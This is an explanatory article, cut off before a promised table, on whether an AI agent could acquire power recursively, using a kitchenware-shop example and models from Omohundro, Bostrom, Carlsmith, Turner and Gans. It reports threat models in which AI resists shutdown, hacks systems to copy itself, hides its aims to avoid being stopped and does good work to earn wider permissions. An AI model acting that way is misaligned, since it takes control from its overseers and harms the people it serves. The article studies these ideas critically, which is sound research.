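# Could an AI acquire power recursively, and what would limit it?

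## What does it mean for an AI to acquire power recursively?

An agent acquires power recursively when it uses the power it already has to gain more, then does the same again from its new position. People often do this, as when a trader uses the profit from one ship to buy a second. The process interests AI risk researchers because it could take an AI system from modest means to a degree of influence that nobody meant to give it. They disagree about how likely that is.

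Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of an online kitchenware shop and tells it to make the shop profitable. The agent starts with a little money, some rented computing power, and a few software tools for writing listings and paying bills. It can order from suppliers and hire staff for physical work such as packing boxes. Each of these is a lever, a means of influence that an agent can use.

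### Agents, goals and power

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. This definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system runs on neural networks or hand-written rules. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set two stricter conditions. The system must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model must be broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets only the first condition, because its model covers only the game. The shop agent needs to meet both. A program that adjusts prices by a fixed rule may make the shop richer, but it cannot decide to rent another server, because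 it has no representation of what a server would do for the shop.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If the shop agent's final goal is profit, finding a cheaper box supplier is an instrumental goal.

Many arguments about AI agents also use expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is an action and o is each of its possible outcomes. Suppose the shop agent counts one dollar of profit as one unit of utility. An advertising campaign costs $1,000 and has an even chance of bringing in $3,000 or nothing, so its expected utility is 500. New packaging would save $300 for certain, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would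 choose the advertising over the packaging.

Omohundro relied heavily on the idea of AI as a utility maximizer. He expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences until they behaved like the rational agents of economics. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious, pointing out that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistencies if it is unlikely to meet anyone who would exploit them. Carlsmith avoided relying on utility maximization at all. To acquire power recursively, an AI only needs to plan well enough to notice and use things that would help it.

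Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever the agent happens to want. Carlsmith similarly describes it as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment, and Alexander Turner and colleagues have built a formal measure, POWER, on the same intuition. Money is the standard example, and the philosopher Adam Bales uses it too. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), he distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Renting a bigger warehouse gives the shop agent more power-to, while becoming the only customer of a small pottery also gives it some power-over. Recursive acquisition is mainly about power-to, with control over people as one means among others.

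### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version of the loop depends only on skill at designing machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast this as the question of how much growth a mind gets from reinvesting its cognitive gains.

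Omohundro also considered how an AI could gain power outside its own machine. His talk used the example of a chess-playing robot, chosen because it sounds harmless. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a sufficiently capable one would resist being switched off. It would also try to break into other computers to copy itself, and to take resources, because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

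Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom instead proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an extreme case, the "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology and other means large enough for one AI to dominate the world.

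In a 2021 report, Carlsmith moved from these general categories to specific means, and for many of them named something that would limit an agent.

| Lever | What an agent might do | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Its own capabilities | Gain new skills or extend old ones | Need for computing power, data and slow real-world trial and error |
| Hacking | Take money, information, computing power or automated infrastructure | The security defenses of the day |
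| Computing power | Run more copies of itself, run faster, train new AI systems | High demand, and chip factories that cost billions of dollars |
| Money | Invest, sell goods and services, steal, win over wealthy people | Its starting position, its abilities and its competitors |
| New technology | Develop better hardware, manufacturing or weapons | Need for laboratories, workers and physical experiments |

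The list also includes social influence, for instance over political debate or the direction of research, and human labor, which an agent might obtain by payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Secrecy matters too, because power is harder to acquire once people notice and try to stop the agent. Carlsmith offered all this partly to make the worry concrete and partly to show that an agent can seek power and fail to get it.

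### The argument in four steps

These authors supplied different parts of the case for a power-acquiring loop. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. A lever helps with many different goals, so agents with very different goals have some reason to get it.
2. Having that lever makes further levers more valuable to the agent, cheaper to get, or reachable for the first time.
3. The agent can find those further levers and use them.
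4. Over many cycles, the gains outrun the costs and the resistance.

The first step is instrumental convergence, which is easy to overstate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of a person's goals, but argues that this is no reason to expect the person to rob a bank, even if they were guaranteed to get away with it, because people also care about fairness and the welfare of others. *Instrumental Divergence*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to test the thesis, supposing that an agent's basic desires are random. Gallow found some general biases,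 including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but concluded that only part of the thesis holds.

In a February 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith refined the point, arguing that showing *some* incentive to seek power tells us very little about whether an agent will seek it. That also depends on the agent's chance of success, how bad failure would be, what the agent would have to do along the way and how good its best alternative is. Step one still holds, but only as the modest claim that the agent has a reason to get the lever, which other reasons may outweigh.

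The second step matters because those other reasons partly depend on how hard power is to acquire. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that few people find it sensible to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. The value of the money is much the same in both cases, but picking up the check takes far less effort. If acquiring one source of power makes the next easier to acquire, an agent that previously had no good reason to seek more may then have one.

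Bostrom gave the clearest account of how this might happen, using technology and resources. Better technology raises the *value* of raw materials, because it widens what an agent can do with them. It also lowers their *cost*. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it could reach a vast stock of matter and energy for the price of one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to gather resources elsewhere, if only to build computers that worked out how to run the planet better, and defenses to protect it. The example is remote, but the shop shows the same pattern on a small scale. Money pays for a second server, on which another copy of the agent compares supplier prices all day. That makes each new supplier worth more to the shop. Larger orders bring lower unit prices. And a hired manager might sign a warehouse lease that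 the landlord would never have offered to a piece of software, which puts a new lever within reach. (Economists call goods that raise each other's value complements, and levers may or may not behave this way in general.)

The second step concerns the agent's incentive to acquire another lever and its access to that lever. The third and fourth steps concern its ability, and they need separate evidence before we can conclude that the loop is complete.

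As for the third, the shop agent may have the catalogs of ten thousand suppliers and every reason to pick the best one, and still pick badly. Bostrom argued that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons, which seems right. But recognizing that a reliable supplier would be useful is much easier than finding one, and easier still than negotiating terms and noticing when deliveries start to slip. Omohundro tended to assume the ability, at least for powerful systems, and expected a self-improving machine to treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. Carlsmith was more cautious. An AI could be far better than the best individual worker but still less capable than the best human organizations with the best tools, and a long way from being able to do anything it wanted.

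The fourth step is a matter of accounting, and small differences in the rate of return have very large effects. Suppose the shop agent starts with $1,000, reinvests everything and gains 20 percent per cycle. It has about $6,200 after ten cycles and about $9.1 million after fifty. If instead the return starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a fifth each cycle, to 16 percent, then 12.8, and so on, the agent has about $1,390 after two cycles, close to the $1,440 it would have at a constant 20 percent. But it will never have more than about $2,600, even though it gains in every cycle.

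So even a run of observed gains does not establish step four. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals could continue the process indefinitely despite steeply falling returns, provided that costs kept falling too. Bostrom added that further acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents with weaker technology or competitors of similar strength. Carlsmith similarly said that anyone who assumes feedback loops in AI progress will explode, rather than peter out, needs to justify that assumption.

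### Two neighboring processes

Discussions of AI often confuse this loop with AI improving AI. Carlsmith's 2021 definitions help to separate them. Recursive self-improvement means that a particular system uses its abilities to improve itself, then does so again with its improved abilities. An intelligence explosion is broader, and covers any AI-driven feedback that makes the most advanced AI capabilities grow explosively for a time. Both are forms of the general loop in which AI capability is the means of gaining more power. The shop agent could gain a lot of power without either, by using money to hire staff, who make sales that bring in more money, while its own code stays the same.

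Companies and investors could do all the reinvesting in an AI feedback loop, so an entire industry might accelerate without any single AI agent acquiring power for itself. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes one loop in AI algorithms, another in chips and a third in robots. In the chip loop, AI workers earn revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips run more and better AI workers. Bales describes a similar economic loop through research funding.

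In the other process, people hand influence to the AI. If the owner of the shop likes the agent's results and gives it the company credit card, and the following year the payroll, the agent has gained power without trying to. Bales uses the word "takeover" only for AI systems that actively seize power, but expects that people will already have entrusted a good deal to such systems. The line between seizing power and being given it will often be blurred, since an agent that plans ahead could do good work in order to earn wider permissions. Carlsmith thought an AI system's main route to power might well be peaceful, through selling useful goods and services.

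Whether the shop agent could keep acquiring power, and how far, depends on several conditions. It depends on whether its levers strengthen or just duplicate each other, and on whether there is a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole loop however much the rest improves. It also depends on the size of the search space, which is the set of actions, plans and combinations of levers among which the agent must find a useful one. The complexity of its environment matters too, meaning the number of distinct situations, hidden facts and interacting parts it has to deal with. Long plans are limited by the prediction horizon, the time after which the agent's forecasts are no better than a simple baseline. Suppliers, rivals, banks and regulators can respond to what the agent does, and the agent's own goal may eventually give it no reason to acquire more.

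## Does each new means of influence make the next one more valuable?

If an agent gains an option, loses none, and nothing else changes, the best result it can achieve doesn't get worse, because it can ignore the new option. If O is the set of outcomes the agent can bring about, and O′ contains all of O and more, then the highest utility in O′ is at least as high as the highest in O. The second step of the argument makes the much stronger and less certain claim that having one means of influence makes others more valuable, easier to get, or reachable for the first time.

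Suppose the shop agent can sell its pans through only one channel at a time. Its own website would bring in $500 a week, and an auction site $300. A third channel worth $400 adds nothing, because the agent would stay with the website. A fourth worth $700 adds $200. The rule holds in both cases, but it gives no reason to expect the tenth channel to add more than the ninth.

The condition that nothing else changes also matters. Gallow pointed out that choosing among more options takes longer, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition. An ability with no drawbacks never leaves an AI worse off, but Gallow noted that this is equally true of birthday candles, and it gives us no reason to expect AIs to collect them.

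### Complements and substitutes

Whether gains feed further gains depends on how levers affect each other's value. Two levers are complements if having one raises the value of adding the other, and substitutes if having one lowers it. The table shows the shop's weekly profit with two pairs of levers, before subtracting the cost of the levers.

| Pair of levers | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | What the second adds without the first | What the second adds with the first |
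|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse, then advertising | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $200 | $900 |
| One delivery firm, then another | $1,000 | $1,600 | $1,500 | $1,700 | $500 | $100 |

Advertising adds only $200 if the shop has no warehouse, because the shop soon runs out of pans, but it adds $900 if the shop has one. A delivery firm is worth $500 to a shop that has no other, but only $100 to a shop that already has a good one.

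A simple test is to take the value of having both levers, subtract the value of each alone, and add the value of having neither. For the warehouse and the advertising, this gives $2,000 − $1,100 − $1,200 + $1,000 = $700. The result is positive, so they are complements. The result for the delivery firms is −$400, so they are substitutes. The $700 is how much more the warehouse adds with advertising ($800) than without it ($100), and the warehouse increases the value of advertising by the same amount.

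Whether two means of influence are complements or substitutes can depend on the situation. Suppose a department store offers the shop a large contract on condition that it can ship 5,000 boxes in a day. If no single delivery firm has enough vans, the two firms become complements, because the shop needs both to win the contract.

If complementarity is written as a product, such as power = money × computing power × access, a zero in any factor makes the whole product zero. An agent with no access to other systems would then have no power, however rich it was. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) rejected a universal formula of this kind for AI risk, arguing that this zero rule needs a separate justification for each pathway. For example, an AI without any tools of its own may still have effects through people who act on what it writes.

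### A model of an agent that gathers resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which having one resource can make it possible to get another. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. Time passes in steps, and each step works as follows.

1. The agent has a pool of resources and divides some or all of it among the regions.
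2. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Doing nothing is always possible.
3. The action may change the state of the region.
4. The action also gives back resources, which may be fewer than the agent put in, the same, or more. These rejoin whatever the agent held in reserve.

The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions, and it follows the feasible plan that maximizes this sum. "Resources" can include technology, since some actions may require a particular machine. The agent may also be unable to affect a distant region until it has obtained and used up the resources needed to travel there. The model can therefore represent the part of step two in which an agent first gains access to new means of influence.

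The key idea is the *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that uses some resources, returns all of them and produces something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had in mind projects like solar panels, which eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. But their formal definition requires every action in the plan to return everything it used, so a panel that takes two years to generate that energy qualifies only if we treat the two years as a single action. Most real investments have a period like this, when the agent has fewer resources for anything else.

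The main theorem concerns a region that the agent doesn't care about. Let *u* be the best utility the agent can get elsewhere without any resources from that region. Suppose that actions in the region could supply the resources for a plan elsewhere with a utility above *u*, without using up anything that plan needs. Then every optimal plan includes some action that produces new resources in the region, because a plan that produces none there can achieve at most *u*, which is less than the available plan achieves.

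Suppose the shop has an empty yard, and the agent doesn't care what happens to it. The agent can make $1,000 a week without using the yard. If it rents the yard out for parking, the income buys extra stock, which raises weekly profit to $1,300, so every optimal plan uses the yard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extended the theorem to agents that care a little about the region. If leaving the yard alone is worth up to $200 to the agent, it will still rent the yard out, because $1,300 is more than $1,000 plus $200. If leaving it alone might be worth $400, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will rent it out.

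Their worked example is a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. In each region, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 per step, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or back. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but it gives some regions more weight than others and one region none. If the other regions together have at least as many 0s as a single region has cells, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the cells in the unweighted region. Giving that region some weight doesn't protect it either, because the agent then burns its 0s or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one.

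The example shows why an agent might take everything within reach, but not that each thing it takes is worth more than the last. Suppose a universe has two regions of six cells each, and the agent cares about only one, which starts with six 0s. Without outside energy, the agent can burn three cells and turn the other three into 1s. Two units of energy from the other region raise the total to four 1s, four units to five, and six units to six. Every two units add one more 1 until the row is full, after which further energy adds nothing.

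Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their agent always finds the best plan, so the model may be a poor guide to what a more limited agent would find. A reader of *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an online summary of their paper, objected more broadly that instrumental convergence is not a mathematical fact and so nobody can prove it. In the reader's view, a toy model can only display it, and researchers then have to ask how much the result depends on the model's details and how closely the model resembles reality. The reader still expected the pattern to appear in many toy models and to be relevant to the real world.

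### Measuring power by what an agent could achieve

The Bit Universe agent has one goal, whereas *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measures how good a position is on average across many possible goals. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state, and the next state depends only on the current state, the agent's action and possibly chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, so at γ = 0.5 a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards the agent can get starting from state s.

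Turner and colleagues then defined POWER as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for state s and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about that reward. The fraction at the front converts a total over an endless future into a weighted average reward per step.

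The graph below adapts one of theirs to the shop.

```
          ┌──> closed              (no way out)
start ────┼──> stall <──> fair     (can stay at the stall, not at the fair)
          └──> shop  <──> depot    (can stay at either)
```

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent in "closed" has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. From "shop" the agent can stay where it is or move to the depot for good, whichever has the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. From "stall" the agent can visit the fair but has to leave again, so even if the fair has the higher reward, the agent gets it only every other step. Its POWER is between the other two, at (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which falls from about 2/3 for an agent that hardly cares about the future to about 7/12 for a very patient one.

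Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem that if the futures available from one state include a copy of all the useful futures available from another, with the states relabeled, then the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions of reward. "Most" here means that, among all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards across the states, at least as many favor the first state as favor the second. If an assignment of rewards makes the stall a better position than the shop, then swapping the stall's reward with the shop's, and the fair's with the depot's, makes the shop the better position. Each assignment that favors the stall is therefore matched by a different one that favors the shop, so the stall can't be favored in more of the rearrangements than the shop.

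Turner and colleagues also proved that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward does best by avoiding any one state it can never leave, including being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. But they counted every rearrangement of rewards equally, and acknowledged that real designers try to choose good reward functions. They also constructed an environment in which seeking POWER is not the best strategy for most reward functions.

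Gallow likewise saw two opposing biases. An early choice that leaves more choices open is part of more possible plans, so an agent with a random goal is more likely to make it. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose them, and Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Thorstad argued that the theorems, even if correct, don't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

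Turner and colleagues' paper shows that POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward that any state offers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, POWER can't go above 1. Because of this limit, POWER can't keep rising by equal steps, let alone growing ones, so the gains from each new means of influence must eventually shrink.

The other result limits how much a reversible move can change POWER. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in a single step, with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Renting a server that is available any day and can be canceled the next therefore adds almost nothing to a patient agent's POWER, which already reflects the option to rent one. Means of influence that are hard to get or hard to give up, such as an import license or a ten-year lease, can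 make a much larger difference.

### When the gains shrink and when they grow

We can calculate how fast the gains shrink in a simple case. Suppose an agent can choose any one of *n* outcomes, and the value of each is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* values are below some number x is xⁿ, so the average value of the best outcome is 1 − 1/(n + 1).

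Now suppose each lever doubles the number of outcomes, as a switch would if the agent could combine it freely with all the others. The table compares this case with one in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. In the second case, the chance that an outcome is worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Half the outcomes are worth less than about 1.4, but one in a hundred is worth more than 10.

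| Levers | Outcomes | Average best value, all values from 0 to 1 equally likely | Gain from the last lever | Average best value, a few very valuable outcomes | Gain from the last lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | – | 2.000 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.167 | 2.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 0.133 | 3.657 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 0.089 | 5.092 | 1.435 |
| 4 | 16 | 16/17 = 0.941 | 0.052 | 7.145 | 2.053 |

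In the first case, the levers are complements if we count outcomes, since the first lever adds one outcome and the fourth adds eight. But they are substitutes if we measure how good an outcome the agent can get. One of the first eight outcomes is probably very good already, so another eight can't improve on it much. The table shows that the agent's options can multiply without each lever being worth more than the last.

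In the other case the gains grow, because every doubling gives the agent another chance at an exceptional outcome. These figures aren't POWER, which Turner and colleagues defined only for rewards with an upper limit. In practice the growth would eventually stop, though it could continue for a long time first. Both cases also assume that the agent can identify the best outcome, which gets harder as the number of outcomes grows.

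The pattern is different again when a goal needs several levers at once. Say the shop agent cares only about importing pans directly from a factory, which requires an import license, a customs broker, a warehouse and a line of credit. Success is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0. If the agent already has three of these levers, getting the fourth raises the value of its position from 0 to 1.

The earlier levers still have some value because they make success more likely. If the agent has an even chance of obtaining each lever it lacks, its chance of success is 1/16 with none, 1/8 with one, 1/4 with two, 1/2 with three and 1 with all four. Each lever adds twice as much to that chance as the one before, as step two describes, but a fifth would add nothing because success is already certain.

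Many real projects probably combine these patterns. Sienicki and Sienicki used an S-shaped curve to illustrate how several risk factors might combine, and the same shape is useful for levers. Suppose the shop's chance of winning a supermarket contract is 2 percent with no levers, 12 percent with one, 50 with two, 88 with three and 98 with four. The four levers add 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points in turn. They are complements at first and substitutes later, so early evidence from such a project would not reliably predict how it ends.

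### Does POWER depend on how we draw the graph?

POWER depends on which states an agent can reach, and therefore on what counts as a separate state. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quoted an objection based on this. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the state of the world includes the blog's contents. Two different series of actions can then never lead to the same state, because the blogs would differ. The graph of states becomes a tree in which every state leads to the same number of new ones.

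The same could happen with the shop. Let the agent type one of two messages at each step, and let the state include a log of everything it has typed. In ten steps it can reach any of 1,024 states, whether it has a million dollars or is bankrupt with nobody reading the messages. If each state has its own independent random reward, the tree ahead looks equally good from every point, so POWER is the same everywhere and money is no longer an advantage. The objector concluded that we need to choose the distribution of rewards carefully, since otherwise POWER depends on arbitrary decisions about how to draw the graph.

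Turner replied that the agent's designers and its environment fix the graph, not the person analyzing it. The designers determine what the agent observes and which actions it can take, and the environment determines what happens after each action. To say that Pac-Man's game-over screen is really a vast number of separate states is to make a false claim about what the agent observes. Turner accepted that if the claim were true, most reward functions would favor dying immediately, because dying would offer the most choice.

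This reply answers the objection that the graph is arbitrary, but it also limits what we can learn from POWER about step two. A lever raises POWER only if it lets the agent make differences that it can observe and that matter for its possible goals. Some AI agents keep a full log of what they have written, and if we gave every possible log its own random reward, POWER would be flat for them too. People rarely give agents goals like that. A shop agent's goal depends on sales, not on the exact wording of its messages. Once we restrict the rewards to goals of this sort, money becomes an advantage again.

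### Which goals and environments make the step true

Each new means of influence is most likely to make the next one more valuable when a goal needs several means together and the agent doesn't have them all yet, or when a few outcomes are far better than the rest and each means gives a real chance of reaching one. The means available in the environment must also do different jobs, and some must be hard to get without the others, like the distant regions Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe.

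The value of a new means of influence tends to fall when it does the same job as existing ones, when most outcomes are about equally good, or when the goal is easy to complete. In Gallow's example of an easy goal, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing new technology or gathering resources would just delay the delivery.

Step two can also hold because each new lever takes fewer resources to acquire, even while the value of each new lever is falling. Suppose again that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and that acquiring each lever takes resources worth 0.1 on the same scale. The agent stops after two levers, because the third would add only 0.089. If each acquisition instead halves the resources needed for the next, the amounts are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and they always stay below the gains. The agent then always has a reason to acquire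 one more lever, but all the levers after the fourth would together add less than 0.06 to the best outcome it can expect.

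## When would such a loop grow, and when would it stall?

An agent can have good reason to get each new lever and still not get far. Over many cycles, the outcome depends on how its rate of gain changes as its power grows. A simple formula separates the main cases:

rate of gain = a × Pᵏ

P is the agent's power, *a* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *k* is the growth exponent. Doubling the agent's power doubles its monthly gain if *k* = 1, less than doubles it if *k* is below 1, and more than doubles it if *k* is above 1. The table shows three agents that all start with a power of 1 and a gain of 0.1 a month.

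| Month | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | – |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | – |

After five months, the first two agents would be hard to tell apart. They differ more clearly in how long each doubling takes. At k = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 months, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. At k = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 months. At k = 2, the doublings take 5 months, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, so infinitely many would fit into ten months. Real growth can't be infinite, so some time before month ten the agent would reach a limit that the formula leaves out.

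A larger *a* speeds up all three agents but doesn't change which of them accelerates. An exponent below 1 doesn't stop the agent from gaining power. At k = 0.5, its power eventually passes any level, though this may take a very long time. The loop stalls completely only if there is also a cost, a loss or a ceiling.

k depends heavily on what the agent can reinvest in. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an economy in which robots can build more robots. Twice as many robot workers with twice as many factories make about twice as many goods, so k is about 1. Today's economy can reinvest its output in factories but not in extra people, and a factory twice the size with the same staff makes less than twice as much, so k is below 1.

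### Upkeep and bad luck

Keeping power usually takes resources. Suppose each agent loses 5 percent of its power a month to rent, repairs and staff turnover. At k = 0.5, the gain is 0.1 × √P and the loss is 0.05 × P. The two are equal at P = 4, so the agent's power levels off there. At k = 1, the agent still grows, but at half the rate it would without the loss. At k = 2, the gain exceeds the loss only if P is above 0.5, so an agent that starts at 0.6 grows faster and faster, while one that starts at 0.4 shrinks to almost nothing.

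Losses can also come at random. Suppose that in each cycle the shop agent stakes all its money on new stock. With probability 0.75 it gains 20 percent, and otherwise it loses half. On average it multiplies its money by 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.025, a gain of 2.5 percent per cycle. But gains and losses compound, so the typical result per cycle is 1.2^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 0.964, a loss of 3.6 percent.

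Over 100 cycles, $1,000 grows to about $11,800 on average, but an agent with the expected 75 wins and 25 losses ends up with about $26. An agent needs at least 80 wins to come out ahead, and has only about a 15 percent chance of getting them. A few very lucky agents account for the high average.

An agent that understands this can stake less. If it risks only a quarter of its money each time, it gains 5 percent or loses 12.5, and the typical path grows by about 0.3 percent per cycle. It could also divide its money among many separate ventures, which would bring its results closer to the average of 2.5 percent, as long as the ventures don't all fail together. If they all depend on one bank account, for example, freezing that account would disrupt all of them at once.

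### Can the agent pay for the next step?

The growth formula assumes that the agent has enough resources to keep going. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that must use what it has already taken to gain more strength. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, which is Bostrom's example. It lives among people ranked by strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person holds. The AI starts with no strength and no resources. Reaching strength s requires c(s) in resources, which could go toward anything from new ways of trading to violence. For the shop agent, the ranking might run from a market stall to a national chain, and "taking" might mean winning all of a competitor's customers.

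The AI has to take from the weak before it can match the strong. If F(y) is the total held by everyone weaker than y, then at every level the AI needs

F(y) > c(y + dy)

where dy is a small further step. In words, the resources gained so far must exceed the cost of reaching the next level.

Suppose everyone holds the same amount and the total is 1, so that F(y) = y. The table compares two costs.

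| Strength reached | Resources taken | Left over if the cost is s²/2 | Left over if the cost is 2s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.469 | cannot pay |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | cannot pay |

With the lower cost, the AI's surplus keeps rising as it gains strength, so it never stalls and ends up stronger than everyone. With the higher cost, the surplus peaks at a strength of 0.25, so an AI that wants to make paperclips would stop there. If it went on anyway, its surplus would reach zero at a strength of 0.5 and it could grow no further.

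The first step is a special case because the AI starts with no resources. Gans concluded that c(0) has to be 0, so that the AI can take from the weakest person at no cost, and noted that philosophers usually fill this gap by supposing the AI persuades people or trades services with them. Suppose instead that the cost is 0.05 + s²/2, where the 0.05 is a fixed starting cost such as a license. An AI with no resources couldn't cover that cost, but once it held a little over 5 percent of all resources, it could cover every later step. A modest gift or loan would then be enough to let an AI that otherwise couldn't start take everything.

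Whether the loop grows also depends on who holds the resources. In this example, the cost is still the lower s²/2, with no fixed starting cost, but the strong hold far more than the weak, so that F(y) = y³. The total is still 1, and an AI that reached the top would again have 0.5 left over. But the weaker half of the population now holds only an eighth of everything, and an AI with a strength below 0.5 can never cover its costs, so it can't earn the money it needs to reach the top.

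The model ranks everyone on a single scale, makes power free to use once the AI has it and doesn't allow the weak to join forces, which in practice they might well do. (Gans used the model mainly to argue that an AI might choose not to create a more powerful successor.)

### Steps that nobody can speed up

Even an agent that has the resources for every step may have to wait. Suppose the shop takes ten days to sell its stock and bring in more, and one of those days is a customs inspection. If the agent does everything else ten times as fast, the cycle takes 1.9 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If it does everything else a hundred times as fast, the cycle is about 9.2 times as fast. The inspection would still take a day even if the other work took no time, so the cycle can be at most ten times as fast. In general, if a fraction *b* of the cycle's original time can't be shortened, the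 cycle can be at most 1/*b* times as fast.

A limit on speed can keep growth from accelerating without stalling it. Suppose an agent has k = 2, so its doublings take 5 months, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and each doubling also requires a shipment that takes a week. The first five doublings take longer than a week anyway, so the shipment doesn't slow them. From the sixth onward, the agent doubles once a week, which is still extremely fast.

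Longer delays matter much more. A loop that gains 20 percent every three months roughly doubles the agent's power in a year. If the same gain takes three years, the agent's power grows about 6 percent a year, which a well-run ordinary company can match.

Scarce inputs can stop the gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can help to improve. Suppose each process uses 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts the improvable process to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if AI cuts it to zero, the total is still 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

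Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows as the neglected process becomes the bottleneck. The growth exponent is above 1 only during the spurt.

### Three loops in AI development

AI that helps improve AI is the best-measured example of such a loop, although so far companies do the reinvesting. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or uses robots to build more chip factories. The table gives rough odds that each loop would speed up on its own once AI did all the work, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

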